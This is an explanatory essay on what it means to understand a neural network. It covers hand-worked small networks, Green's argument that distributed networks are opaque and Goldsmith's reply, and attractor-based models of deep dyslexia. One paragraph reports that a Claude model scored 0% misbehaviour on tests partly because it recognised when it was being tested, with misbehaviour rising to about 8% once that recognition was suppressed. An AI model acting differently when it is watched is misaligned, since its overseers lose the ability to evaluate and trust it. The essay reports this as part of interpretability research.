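# Does understanding a neural network require knowing how its units interact?

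## What a neural network computes and what it means to understand one

An artificial neural network is a computer program, loosely modelled on the brain, in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along connections of differing strength. In the 1980s, psychologists used small networks to model how people read, remember and learn grammar. Much larger networks now recognise images and, as large language models, write prose and computer code.

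Many of the people who build neural networks say they do not know how they work, even though they can inspect every number in a network, stop it partway through a calculation, change one value and run it again. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the AI company Anthropic's index of its own research on the subject, opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". By September 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading AI company had a team working to find out what its own systems were doing. Not everyone agrees that networks are so poorly understood. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most of the individual elements even in very large models.

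In 1998 the psychologist Christopher Green argued that neural networks explain little about the mind, partly because nobody can say how their many elements together produce the right behaviour. Morris Goldsmith replied that a network's higher-level properties explain its behaviour. They disagreed partly about how networks work and partly about what should count as understanding one.

### Units, weights and training

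The simple elements are units. Each holds one number at a time, its activation, and each connection between two units carries another number, its weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the basic rule as a product:

influence of unit *i* on unit *u* = activation of *i* × weight of the connection from *i* to *u*

A unit adds up the positive and negative influences that reach it and turns the sum into its own activation. A common rule is to set the activation to 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and to 0 otherwise. Other units use a smooth curve. Input units take their values from outside the network (the brightness of a pixel, for example), output units give the network's output, and hidden units lie in between. *Interaction* is the general term for how activations combine, through the weights, to produce later activations and finally the output.

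The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out that because all the units compute much the same simple function, what a network can do must depend mainly on its weights. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky says the weights play the role of the program in a conventional computer.

Nobody writes this program by hand. Even a network with 100 input units, 100 output units and nothing in between has 10,000 weights if every input connects to every output. A training procedure starts the weights at random values, presents an example, compares the output with the right answer and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a network without hidden units, the delta rule does this:

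change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × input activation

If an output unit reaches 0.4 when it should have reached 1, and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight of its connection from an input unit at 1 increases by 0.06. The errors shrink over many passes through the examples.

A hidden unit has no desired output to put into this formula. Backpropagation, the method that revived the field in the 1980s, instead calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error and adjusts the weights accordingly. The puzzle arises because the designer specifies the task and the procedure but never assigns a function to any hidden unit. The author of an ordinary program puts in each step for a reason, whereas with a trained network, as the safety researcher Alex Mallen told Axios, "you're sort of growing it".

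### Five units, worked by hand

A network can be small enough that we can follow all of its arithmetic. Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, gives an example with five units. Inputs A and B feed hidden units C and D, which feed the output E. The weights into C are 0.5 from A and 0.3 from B. The weights into D are 0.4 from A and 0.2 from B. The weights into E are 1.5 from C and 0.8 from D. C and D pass on their weighted sums, and E takes the value 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 1.0.

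Set A to 1 and B to 0:

- C = (1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.3) = 0.5
- D = (1 × 0.4) + (0 × 0.2) = 0.4
- sum at E = (0.5 × 1.5) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.75 + 0.32 = 1.07

Since 1.07 is more than 1.0, the output is 1. Green stops there, but the other three cases take only a minute.

| A | B | C | D | Sum at E | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.07 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0 |
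| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.68 | 1 |

The output column is the same as the A column. Through the two hidden units, A contributes 1.07 to the sum at E and B contributes 0.61, so the sum is 1.07A + 0.61B. This sum exceeds the threshold whenever A is on, whether or not B is on, but B alone is not enough to exceed it.

This account of the interactions is complete, but it doesn't show what the network is for. A might stand for "has hooves" or "the alarm is ringing". The weights alone don't determine which logical function the network computes, because that also depends on E's threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, E goes to 1 only when both inputs are on, which is AND, while with a threshold of 0.5 it goes to 1 when at least one input is on, which is OR. People also supply the reading of 1 as "true" and 0 as "false", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes of a similar three-unit network.

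Green's example is limited evidence because he chose the weights to illustrate the sums, so there was no purpose to find. He says that it "calculated nothing of importance". Training does adjust a network's weights for some task, and its makers usually know which. Still, a person can evidently know all of a network's arithmetic without knowing its purpose.

The five-unit network is also easier to understand than it looks, because C and D only add, and layers that only add can be replaced by a single sum. Hidden units in most working networks apply a nonlinear function to their sums, so their layers can't be combined this way. The standard example of a function that needs such hidden units is exclusive or, which outputs 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that no network without hidden units can compute it. The output must be 0 when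 both inputs are off, so the threshold cannot be negative. Each input alone must switch the output on, so each input's weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, so the output is 1 when both inputs are on, and it should be 0.

One hidden unit solves the problem. The unit, H, outputs 1 only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output with a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. Turning on the first input switches the output on if the second input is off, but switches it off if the second input is on, so nobody can state the first input's role without mentioning the second. A large network can have dependencies like this among thousands of units in every layer.

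### One unit per item, or one pattern per item

Hidden units raise a further difficulty, which is that a single one may not stand for anything nameable. Suppose a network has to code three animals on three units. It could do so in either of these ways:

| Animal | Localist code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 |
| Pig | 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 |
| Dog | 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 |

In the localist code, each unit stands for one animal. In the distributed code, each animal is a pattern over the units, and each unit helps code two animals. When the first unit is on, the animal could be a horse or a dog, and you can tell which only from the other units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) define the two schemes this way in *Distributed Representations*.

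Their argument for the distributed scheme is that it is efficient. If each unit responds whenever a point falls inside its own zone of some space, such as a dot's position on a sheet of paper, the pattern of active units changes each time the point crosses the edge of a zone. Larger zones overlap more, so the point crosses more edges and the pattern distinguishes more positions. With *n* zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, accuracy is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore improves accuracy 32-fold. The network becomes harder to understand one unit at a time, because each unit specifies the position less precisely even as the combination specifies it more precisely.

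Because items share units, every pair of items looks the same in the table's distributed code. A horse and a pig together switch on all three units, and so does any other pair. Hinton and colleagues therefore claim the advantage of distributed codes only when few items are present at once.

Researchers have to investigate how far a given network distributes its codes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, vowels and consonants correspond to two different patterns across all the hidden units. NETtalk has no unit for vowels. Other networks use more local codes. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes an experiment in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem and then disabled its 16 hidden units one at a time. The damage was more severe and more specific when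 the disabled unit had a more local role.

Someone can know what each unit in a network stands for without knowing how the units jointly produce a result. This is possible even in a localist network, which looks easy to understand because every unit has a label. Hinton and colleagues cautioned that people who wire up a network by hand will readily think they understand its behaviour, but if that behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences, "this understanding can often be illusory".

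### Four things "understanding" can mean

People arguing about neural networks tend to blur several meanings of "understanding". Someone who says they understand a network may mean that they can predict its outputs, change its behaviour on purpose, say what its internal states stand for, or briefly explain why the output follows from the input.

Predicting a network's output is trivial in one sense, because anyone who has the weights can run it. Prediction becomes an achievement when it uses a method shorter than running the network and extends to inputs nobody has tried. It need not involve the mechanism at all. As the philosopher Ron McClamrock notes in *Marr's Three Levels* (1991), people predict a computer's answer to an arithmetic problem without knowing anything about semiconductors.

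*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats control as a separate goal from prediction. Control, too, can be achieved with little understanding of how a network's units interact. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case involving Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored 0% for misbehaviour on the company's existing tests, in large part because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The pattern was the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. The researchers needed some idea of what it stood for, but they did not need to know how the model's units produced or used it. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic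 Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said bluntly that the effort to achieve near-complete understanding had contributed little to this result.

Claims about what a network's internal states stand for are risky, because plausible labels are easy to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which a statistical error made regions of a dead fish's brain appear to respond to human emotions. The paper reports that several standard methods of analysis can similarly give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Such networks have learned nothing, so the explanations cannot describe anything they learned to do.

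The remaining sense, a short account of why the output follows, is the most demanding. The account must be short because a complete list of multiplications also shows why the output follows, but no one could survey that list for a large network. For the five-unit network, the short account is that the output copies A because A's two paths together clear the threshold and B's do not. This explains the output without assigning any meaning to C or D, so an explanation does not always require labelling the units. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued something similar for large models, which *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes as decomposing networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that the team's priorities had moved substantially away from that aim, towards work that would benefit safety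 sooner.

### Levels of explanation

A short account has to omit some details, and which ones it may omit depends on the level at which it explains. The usual vocabulary comes from the vision researcher David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that any information-processing machine needs explaining at three levels. He used a cash register as an example. At the level of the problem, the register does addition. At the level of the algorithm, it might represent numbers in Arabic numerals and add them column by column, carrying when a column passes 9. At the level of physical realisation, it uses notched wheels or electronic circuits. Many algorithms can solve the same problem, and each can run on many kinds of machine.

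Understanding the higher levels also helps in studying the lower ones. McClamrock gives the example of somebody who thinks the heart's function is to make noise and so studies the resonant frequency of its chambers. That person could measure everything correctly and still miss that the heart pumps blood. An investigator who knows every activation in a network but not the network's task is in much the same position.

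McClamrock, however, objects to fixing the number of levels at three. A computer may run one program on top of another on top of a third, so we have to discover how many levels of organisation a particular system has. Neural networks support his point. The arithmetic of units and weights is an algorithm relative to the chip that runs it. If the network is also adding numbers or parsing a sentence, the same arithmetic implements a further algorithm. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the network while one says that the interactions among units are the explanation and the other says that they are detail beneath it.

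The first question is whether understanding a network, especially explaining why it produces the outputs it does, requires knowing how its units interact, or whether a higher-level account is enough. The second is whether anyone can find out how the units interact in a network of realistic size, or whether some barrier would remain no matter how good the methods became.

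## Green's case that the workings of distributed networks cannot be fathomed

Green (1998) published *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* in *Psycoloquy*, an electronic journal that invited other researchers to comment on an article and its author to respond. He argued that we learn very little about the mind from connectionist models, which are neural networks built to imitate a mental ability such as reading or remembering. The article drew more than a dozen commentaries and replies.

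One of these was by Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*. According to Goldsmith, Green holds that the ways units interact to produce behaviour are "generally unfathomable", and paragraphs 15–17 and 20 of Green's article caricature a network as something that not even its builder can explain. The word "unfathomable" is Goldsmith's. In a 2001 paper, Green described an imaginary network and wrote that it is "well-nigh impossible to say exactly why the network works", which does not quite rule out an explanation. He also called units and connections "strictly speaking, uninterpretable", which is more absolute, but there he was denying that they stand for concepts or beliefs.

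### How a theoretical term earns its place

In a shorter version of the 1998 article under the same title, Green begins with how scientific theories justify referring to things that people cannot observe, alongside those they can. In Green's view, the justification comes partly from the specific role each unobservable thing plays in the theory. Gregor Mendel never saw a gene, but he supposed that each gene was responsible for a particular trait, and on that basis he correctly predicted the proportions in which traits would appear in later generations. Even a gene with no visible effect had a role in his theory. A pea plant with one version of a gene for tallness and one for shortness grows tall, but if you cross two such plants, about a quarter of the offspring inherit the shortness version from both parents and grow short. The theory could not account for these short plants without the hidden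 version.

Green's example from psychology is the model of memory that Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin described in 1971. Information enters a short-term store, which holds a limited number of items for as long as the person keeps rehearsing them. With enough rehearsal some items pass into a long-term store, which has no effective limit and needs no rehearsal. Nobody can see either store, but psychologists accepted them partly because the model's account of what each did was precise enough for experimenters to try to block one and study the other alone.

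The clearest case is Robert Berwick's 1985 computer model of grammar. It is symbolic, which means that its parts are rules and variables with nameable roles. One rule, ATTACH-NOUN, is there because without it the program would leave nouns unattached to noun phrases and produce ungrammatical results.

### Unit 123

If someone asks why a network contains a particular unit, such as unit 123, Green thinks the right answer is probably "No reason in particular", because the network would do just as well without it. He counts every unit and connection as a theoretical entity, so a typical model has hundreds or thousands of them, and none has a job like that of a gene, a memory store or a grammatical rule. You know what will go wrong if you remove the rule ATTACH-NOUN, but not what will go wrong, or whether anything will, if you remove unit 123.

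If a network with 326 units correctly predicts how people perform some task, Green says it would be absurd to take this as confirmation that exactly 326 units govern the task in people. A network with 325 or 327 units, or even 300 or 350, might have done as well. In the abstract of the 1998 article, Green calls many features of such models "relatively optional". If most of a model's details are optional, its correct predictions confirm hardly any of them.

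A modeller could instead say that the model tests only the general design, such as the layers and the learning rule. Green thinks this claim is too weak to have much scientific value. He draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a hypothesis matters to the extent that a test could refute it. The claim that some network of roughly this kind can do the task is very hard to refute.

This conclusion is hasty, because general claims about design can be proved false. Minsky and Papert, for example, disproved the very general claim that a network without hidden units can compute exclusive or. French and Cleeremans (1999) objected on other grounds. They expected that as researchers placed more detailed constraints on what networks had to do, those constraints would determine the networks' size, layout and learning rules. That may happen, but a forecast doesn't establish what the 326-unit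 network confirms today.

### The historian's 72 hidden units

Green's best-known illustration is about history rather than psychology. A historian wants to understand revolutions and trains a network on past uprisings. The input units encode the state of the economy, the morale of the population, the political ideas in circulation and so on. The output units encode whether the result was a revolution, an uprising that forced real change, one that the government defused with superficial concessions, or one that it put down by force. Exactly 72 hidden units connect the inputs to the outputs, and the historian describes them as "a distributed representation of the socio-political situation of the time". The network works very well. In one version, it even reproduces events in the right order over several years.

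Green concludes that the historian has not learned very much about revolutions from the network. Its 72 hidden units do not show that revolutions involve 72 of anything. If the units had corresponded to political leaders or parties, the historian might have been able to claim that he had learned something. But he can only repeat that they are a distributed representation and point out that the network's outputs are right.

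A network may also fit the data too easily because it has so many adjustable weights. Green suspects that networks owe some of their success over symbolic programs to these extra "degrees of freedom". If the historian's network has 20 inputs and five outputs, it has 20 × 72 + 72 × 5 = 1,800 weights, and there may be only a hundred or so uprisings to fit. It could get every one of them right without learning anything general about revolutions.

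The usual check for memorisation is to hold back some examples during training and test the network on them afterwards. Green had done this with his own network, LOGINET2, which worked on propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". He reports that he trained it on 80% of the standard transformations, such as rewriting "if *p* then *q*" as "not-*p* or *q*", and that it then got the other 20% right. So LOGINET2 had not merely memorised its examples, and an excess of weights can't be the whole explanation of its success.

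Even so, Green points out that infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data. A little algebra shows why. Suppose a rule f(*x*) gives the right value at *n* observed points, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Then the following rule gives the right values too:

f(*x*) + *c* × (*x* − *x*₁) × (*x* − *x*₂) × … × (*x* − *x*ₙ)

At each observed point one of the brackets is zero, so the added term is also zero for any value of *c*. Every choice of *c* gives a rule that matches all the data, and any two of these rules disagree everywhere else. The 20% that LOGINET2 got right only adds more data points. Green says that a network with the right outputs captures the data at hand, but that this gives us no reason to believe there is anything particularly "cognitive" about how it does so.

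Taken alone, the argument from finite data would also count against Mendel's theory, which fits only finitely many peas, and Atkinson and Shiffrin's model, which fits only finitely many experiments. If it counts less against these theories than against a network, that is because researchers can test their parts separately, so the argument depends on the earlier one about parts with jobs. It does apply to the inside of a network, where later proofs show that several different circuits (parts that could each carry out a behaviour) can fit the same behaviour.

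### Optional units and opaque workings

Green makes two complaints. He says that units are optional, because the network would do as well without any one of them. He also says that how the units work together is opaque, because nobody can explain how they arrive at the right answer. He switches between these complaints without saying so, and a reader could easily conclude that a network must be opaque because its units are optional.

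That doesn't follow. In the previous section's distributed code for three animals, a horse was 1 1 0, a pig 0 1 1 and a dog 1 0 1. Deleting the first unit leaves 1 0, 1 1 and 0 1, which are still all different, and deleting either of the other units also leaves three different patterns. The code can therefore do without any one unit, although whatever reads it would need adjusting. Yet we can understand the code completely, since all of it fits in a small table.

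A referee of Green's article suggested that the theoretical entity is the unit as a general type, just as physicists explain a gas by large numbers of molecules of a general type. Green replied that there is plenty of independent evidence for molecules, whereas modellers posit units solely to make networks behave as they want. This reply is fair if the issue is whether anything in the mind corresponds to a unit, but it doesn't help show that a network's workings can't be understood. Physicists can explain the pressure in a balloon well, even though removing any one molecule has no noticeable effect and nobody can follow the collisions one by one.

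Opacity also does not depend on having optional units. Green concedes in a footnote that performance must eventually drop if you keep removing units. Researchers typically use many more units than that minimum, because extra units speed up learning and help the network to generalise. If somebody trimmed a network until every remaining unit was necessary, it might be no easier to understand. It might even be harder, if each unit had to do more kinds of work.

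"Optional" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a designer could have built a network without the unit, or that someone could remove the unit from the finished network. These differ in Green's own five-unit example, where the sum at the output E was 1.07A + 0.61B, the threshold was 1.0, and the output copied A. If you remove hidden unit D, the sum falls to 0.75A + 0.45B, which exceeds the threshold only when both inputs are on. The network now computes AND, so D is not optional in the finished network. But a designer could have left D out from the start and given C a weight of 2.5 into E. The sum would then be 1.25A + 0.75B, and the output would still copy A. The point about 326 or 325 units shows at most that units are optional for the designer. Whether unit 123 is optional in a particular trained network depends on that network, and you can find out by removing the unit.

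The complaints that units are optional and that a network's workings are opaque have a common source. When a network spreads its codes over many units, it can often tolerate the loss of one unit, but it also becomes hard to say what any single unit is for. This explains why optional units and opaque workings often occur together, though neither proves the other.

Optional units arguably even help with explanation. Two years before the *Psycoloquy* article, Green and Vervaeke (1996), in *What Kind of Explanation, If Any, Is a Connectionist Net?*, borrowed the philosopher Stephen Yablo's account of causes, on which a cause must be enough for its effect but no more than enough. In their example, a bridge collapses when a steel bolt suddenly snaps. The cause is that the bolt snapped suddenly, since the bridge would have survived a slow break. The cause does not include the bolt being steel, since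 a zinc bolt that snapped as suddenly would also have brought the bridge down. If a network would give the same answer without unit 123, that unit is like the steel, and a good explanation of the answer should leave it out. An explanation can't leave out all the units on these grounds, because removing them all would stop the network. It has to include something about them collectively, and the fact that individual units are optional does not show whether anyone can find out what that is. Goldsmith replies that people can, by looking at the network's higher-level properties.

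### Green's evidence for opacity

Green's claim that distributed networks are opaque therefore needs separate support. The historian example provides little, because the historian is imaginary and Green stipulates that the 72 units correspond to nothing in history or politics. LOGINET2 is better evidence because it is a real network.

Green compares LOGINET2 with the Logic Theorist, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that carried out logical deductions. You can point to the part of the Logic Theorist that turns "if *p* then *q*" into "not-*p* or *q*", but LOGINET2 has no such part. Its input units encode the first expression and its output units the second, and a person can read both. The hidden units between them make this conversion and, by the same process, carry out the De Morgan transformations, which turn "and" into "or" and the reverse. Green says nobody can characterise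 the hidden units' activity in logical terms, only in terms of the mathematics of activation and learning.

Green has shown that LOGINET2 lacks a separate part for each rule, but not that its activity has no logical description. Both kinds of rewriting change the connective and alter where the "not" goes, so a network could sensibly use one shared process for both, and a description of that process would be a logical description of the network's activity. This is only a guess about LOGINET2, but Green's 2001 paper contains no analysis of the hidden units that would rule it out. So the evidence for opacity consists of one small network and its builder's report that he could not interpret its hidden layer.

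Green also concedes that a simulation increases our knowledge if someone can interpret its internal activity, and that it then deserves consideration as a scientific theory. Much of his case would therefore no longer hold if researchers learned to interpret hidden units, and he doesn't show that they can't.

However, Green would accept only some interpretations of a network's units. In 2001 he distinguished two senses in which part of a model can represent something. In a diagram of an atom, a white circle represents a proton, which doesn't itself represent anything. In a theory of the mind, a symbol may represent a person's belief, which in turn represents how the person takes the world to be. Green asks what a unit corresponds to in the person, as the circle corresponds to the proton. If we discovered that a hidden unit in a reading model responds to vowels, we would learn something about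 how the model works, but we still wouldn't know whether anything in a human reader corresponds to that unit. Someone who only wants to know how a network produces its outputs can ignore this demand, because they aren't using the network as a theory of anything else.

### Units as neurons

Green thought the only way his opponents could meet the demand at the time was to treat networks as literal models of the brain. Each unit would then correspond to a neuron, and there is independent evidence that neurons exist. Nobody would expect a single unit to stand for a concept, since nobody expects a single neuron to do so.

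The units of most networks don't behave like neurons. Green cites a 1986 chapter by Francis Crick and C. Asanuma, who listed five properties that units typically have and neurons rarely or never do, and two that neurons have and units rarely do. The most important mismatch is that a unit normally excites some of the units it connects to and inhibits others, which few neurons in the mammalian brain do. The philosopher Paul Churchland, a strong supporter of connectionism, admitted that this mixture is essential to the models' success. Some modellers answer that a unit stands for a small circuit of neurons. Green notes that a defender of symbolic programs could say the same about the parts of those programs, because a few neurons can also be wired to compute the operations of ordinary logic.

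Green later tested his own remedy in his dissertation, *Do Connectionist Networks Model Cognition?* (2004), by running several simulations in which he added back neurological details that networks leave out. The networks performed considerably worse, and extra computing resources did not seem to solve the problem. The set of simulations was small, but the results suggest that modellers can't simply add the realism of neurons to ordinary networks and keep their performance.

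Treating the units as neurons would address only half of Green's complaint. The number of units would no longer be arbitrary, because a piece of brain contains a definite number of neurons. But a perfect copy of that piece of brain would be as hard to understand as the original. Someone could fully justify every unit in the copy and still not know how the units work together.

### Networks as laboratory animals

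McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, had already argued that networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories. He was more hopeful than Green, however, and thought that networks may still help people to develop theories. Green describes McCloskey's analogy with animal research. When researchers cannot experiment on people, they experiment on animals and generalise the results. They could do the same with networks, which they can alter however they like and whose structure they know exactly.

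Green objects that rats are useful because they share much of our physiology and evolutionary history, whereas there is no reason to assume at the outset that a network resembles a person in any relevant way. He also argues that running a network isn't really an experiment, because a network is a formal system whose output follows from its weights and inputs as a theorem follows from axioms. Running the program and looking at the result is therefore like asking a mathematician to solve a problem and looking at the answer.

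The objection about rats is a good one if the aim is to learn about people, but it has no force if the aim is to learn about the network, because then the researchers are experimenting on the very thing they want to understand. The point about formal systems makes it harder to maintain that a network is strictly unfathomable. If every output is the last line of a derivation whose steps are all available, no fact about the mechanism is hidden, though people still lack a version of the derivation short enough to grasp.

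### Giving every unit a label

Grainger and Jacobs (1998), in *Localist Connectionism Fits the Bill*, accept much of Green's complaint but argue that it applies only to networks that use distributed codes on their hidden units. They recommend localist networks such as the interactive activation model, which James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981 to explain how people recognise letters. Its units stand for things like letters and words. All the units process their inputs in the same way, and a unit stands for a particular word only because of its position in the network.

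Localist networks provide the kind of explanation Green asked for. A researcher can say, for example, that the model contains a certain unit because without it the model could not recognise the word "horse". Grainger and Jacobs add that localist networks make it easy to compare theories, because researchers can build two models that differ in a single feature and see which fits the data better.

Doing without hidden units that lack nameable meanings has serious drawbacks, though. Green himself says these units are a crucial part of what lets networks learn a subject more or less from scratch, generalise to new cases and keep working after damage. A model with one unit for "horse" loses the word if it loses the unit. Localist codes also need more units. Twenty on-off units can stand for only 20 words if each word has its own unit, but they can form 1,048,576 different patterns.

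Labels create a further difficulty because someone has to decide what deserves one. For example, "horse" and "horses" could have separate units, or they could share a unit and have another for the plural. Someone also has to decide how to treat a made-up word that a reader can pronounce but has never seen. Some localist networks can learn their weights, but others, including the interactive activation model, are wired by hand. In those, the modeller supplies the categories, so studying the network can't uncover a category that nobody had thought of. The remedy is also only advice about which networks to build, so it doesn't help someone who already has a distributed network and wants to know how it works.

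Labels don't make the interactions simple either. Grainger and Jacobs acknowledge that models tend to become less transparent as they grow more complex, and they claim only that localist models may offer the best trade-off between clarity and precision. In these models, units for similar words become active together and inhibit one another. With thousands of word units, the modeller can identify every competing word by its label but must still work out why one of them won.

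## The reply that networks are explained by their higher-level properties

Green treated every unit and connection as a theoretical entity and found that hardly any of them had a role. Goldsmith thinks the theoretical terms of a connectionist model are instead "more abstract characterizations of the functional properties of the networks", such as the way a network settles from a rough first answer into a definite one. He says modellers know more about these properties than Green allows, partly because they have techniques for analysing hidden units, and that "there is no principled limit on our ability to understand these properties". He also thinks the properties can help psychologists whether or not the brain works in a similar way.

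Green wanted modellers to treat units as neurons, but they don't have to if Goldsmith is right about the brain. Goldsmith places networks at Marr's algorithmic level, where psychologists judge a theory by whether it accounts for known results and predicts new ones. He says this style of computing would deserve study even if it were completely artificial and called the "Von Brain machine". Smolensky had also argued that network models have their own level, below symbols and above neurons. But someone who only wants to understand a network can accept all this and still ask whether its functional properties explain what it does.

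### Theories come from modellers

Goldsmith agrees with McCloskey's *Networks and Theories* that a network is not a theory. "Theories are put forward by scientists, not by models," he writes. A modeller tries different layouts, input codes and learning rules, works out which matter, and then presents the theory in an article.

On this view, Green's historian stopped before finding out why his network succeeds. This is a fair answer to Green, but it also means that a working network explains nothing until somebody has identified the property responsible for its success. Goldsmith therefore needs cases in which somebody has identified it.

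McClelland (2009), in *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science*, describes an example from his own work in the 1970s. Many psychologists assumed that the mind performs a task in stages, each of which finishes before the next begins. If one change slows the first stage by 50 milliseconds and another slows the second by 30, the two together should slow the response by 80. Psychologists therefore took additive delays as evidence of separate stages. McClelland simulated stages that continuously passed partial results to one another and found that the delays were still generally additive, so they were not good evidence that one stage finishes before the next begins. This conclusion is not about any particular unit, and McClelland could draw it only because he had kept the model very simple. He also warns that a good fit to the data never establishes that a model gives the true explanation.

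Goldsmith also borrows a distinction from the psychologist Mark Seidenberg, who wrote in 1993 that descriptive theories summarise the results in one area and predict more of them, whereas explanatory theories derive the results from a few concepts that researchers have independent reasons to accept. Seidenberg's example was a network for reading aloud that he and McClelland published in 1989. The traditional account had one mental process for words that follow the spelling rules and another for exceptions. The network used a single process for both kinds of word and for made-up words, and it had no separate entry for any word. Seidenberg wanted to derive claims like these from general principles about networks and facts about the task. Goldsmith thinks Green was asking for a descriptive theory.

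The example shows that a model can imply a substantial claim about the mind even if none of its units has a function of its own, but not that anyone understands the network. A person could know that a single process handles every word without knowing how that process works. Goldsmith's main example, about a reading disorder, goes further.

### A damaged network that misreads words

People who develop deep dyslexia after brain damage misread words as others with related meanings, such as "river" as "ocean". Nearly all also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals", and mixed errors, such as reading "shirt" as "skirt". Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, explain that this combination is puzzling because, if damage to a system for meanings caused the semantic errors and damage to a system for recognising print caused the visual ones, some patients should have only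 one kind of damage. Most earlier theories had to suppose that patients had several injuries at once.

In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice built a network that converted spellings into meanings. It had 28 input units for letters in particular positions, and 68 meaning units for properties such as "brown", "has legs" and "found on farms". Forty hidden units linked the letters to the meanings. Another 60 hidden units, called clean-up units, received activation from the meaning units and sent activation back, so the network could revise its first answer over several rounds. The network had about 3,300 connections, because Hinton and Shallice included only a random quarter of the possible ones between layers.

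They trained it on 40 short words, eight each for animals, body parts, foods, indoor objects and outdoor objects. After about 1,000 passes through the list, every meaning unit came within 0.1 of its correct value for every word. Then they damaged the network by removing units or connections at random or by adding noise to the weights, and presented all the words again. They counted a result as a response only if it was close to the meaning of some known word and clearly closer to that word than to any other. Otherwise they recorded no response.

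If the input was "cat", the response "cot" was a visual error, "dog" a semantic error, "rat" a mixed error and "mug" an unrelated one. Damage anywhere in the network, except to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, produced visual, semantic and mixed errors more often than random guessing would have. So a single injury was enough to produce all three kinds of error. Its location mainly affected their proportions, with more visual errors when the damage was near the letters and more semantic errors when it was near the meanings.

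### Why one injury causes two kinds of error

Hinton and Shallice's explanation relies on attractors, which are patterns that a network settles into from many nearby starting patterns. Two units are enough to make some. Suppose that X and Y each have a connection to themselves with a weight of 2 and a connection to each other with a weight of −1. They update together, and any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1:

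new X = 2X − Y

new Y = 2Y − X

If X starts at 0.6 and Y at 0.4, they move to 0.8 and 0.2, then to 1 and 0, and stay there. They end at 1 and 0 whenever X starts higher, and at 0 and 1 whenever Y starts higher. These two final patterns are attractors, and the starting patterns that lead to an attractor are its basin of attraction.

Now remove the connection from X to Y, so that new Y = 2Y:

| Round | Intact X | Intact Y | Damaged X | Damaged Y |
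|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From the same start, the damaged network settles into the other attractor. Its answer is wrong, but it isn't blurred.

In the reading network, the meaning of each word is an attractor in a space with 68 dimensions, one for each meaning unit. The letters produce a rough first pattern, and the clean-up loop moves it to the nearest familiar meaning. This helps with words like "cat" and "cot", which look alike but have quite different meanings, because networks have difficulty learning to give very different outputs for similar inputs. With attractors, the first patterns for the two words can be close together as long as they fall in different basins.

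The basin for "cat" is therefore near the basin for "cot", because the two words are spelled alike and so start close together, and near the basin for "dog", because the two meanings are alike and so their attractors are close together. Damage between the letters and the meanings shifts the starting point, while damage to the clean-up loop shifts the boundaries of the basins. Either kind of damage can leave the starting point for "cat" in the basin for "cot" or "dog".

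### Changing the network and keeping the attractors

Hinton and Shallice had drawn their conclusion from essentially one design, many of whose details were arbitrary. Plaut and Shallice rebuilt it and made five others. They damaged each network at nine levels of severity, removing between 5% and 70% of a set of connections, and repeated each kind of damage 20 times. After damage to the connections leaving the letter units, the errors divided up as follows:

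| Network | Visual | Mixed | Semantic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt original | 30.3% | 36.5% | 24.6% | 8.5% |
| No direct connections between meaning units | 46.7% | 14.9% | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| All possible connections between layers, fewer hidden units | 53.4% | 14.4% | 10.3% | 21.9% |
| Clean-up before the meaning units | 45.3% | 22.8% | 21.3% | 10.6% |
| No separate clean-up units | 43.7% | 21.3% | 15.2% | 19.8% |
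| Clean-up units plus feedback to the other hidden units | 45.0% | 17.4% | 18.7% | 18.9% |
| Random wrong answers | 29.9% | 6.2% | 11.8% | 52.2% |

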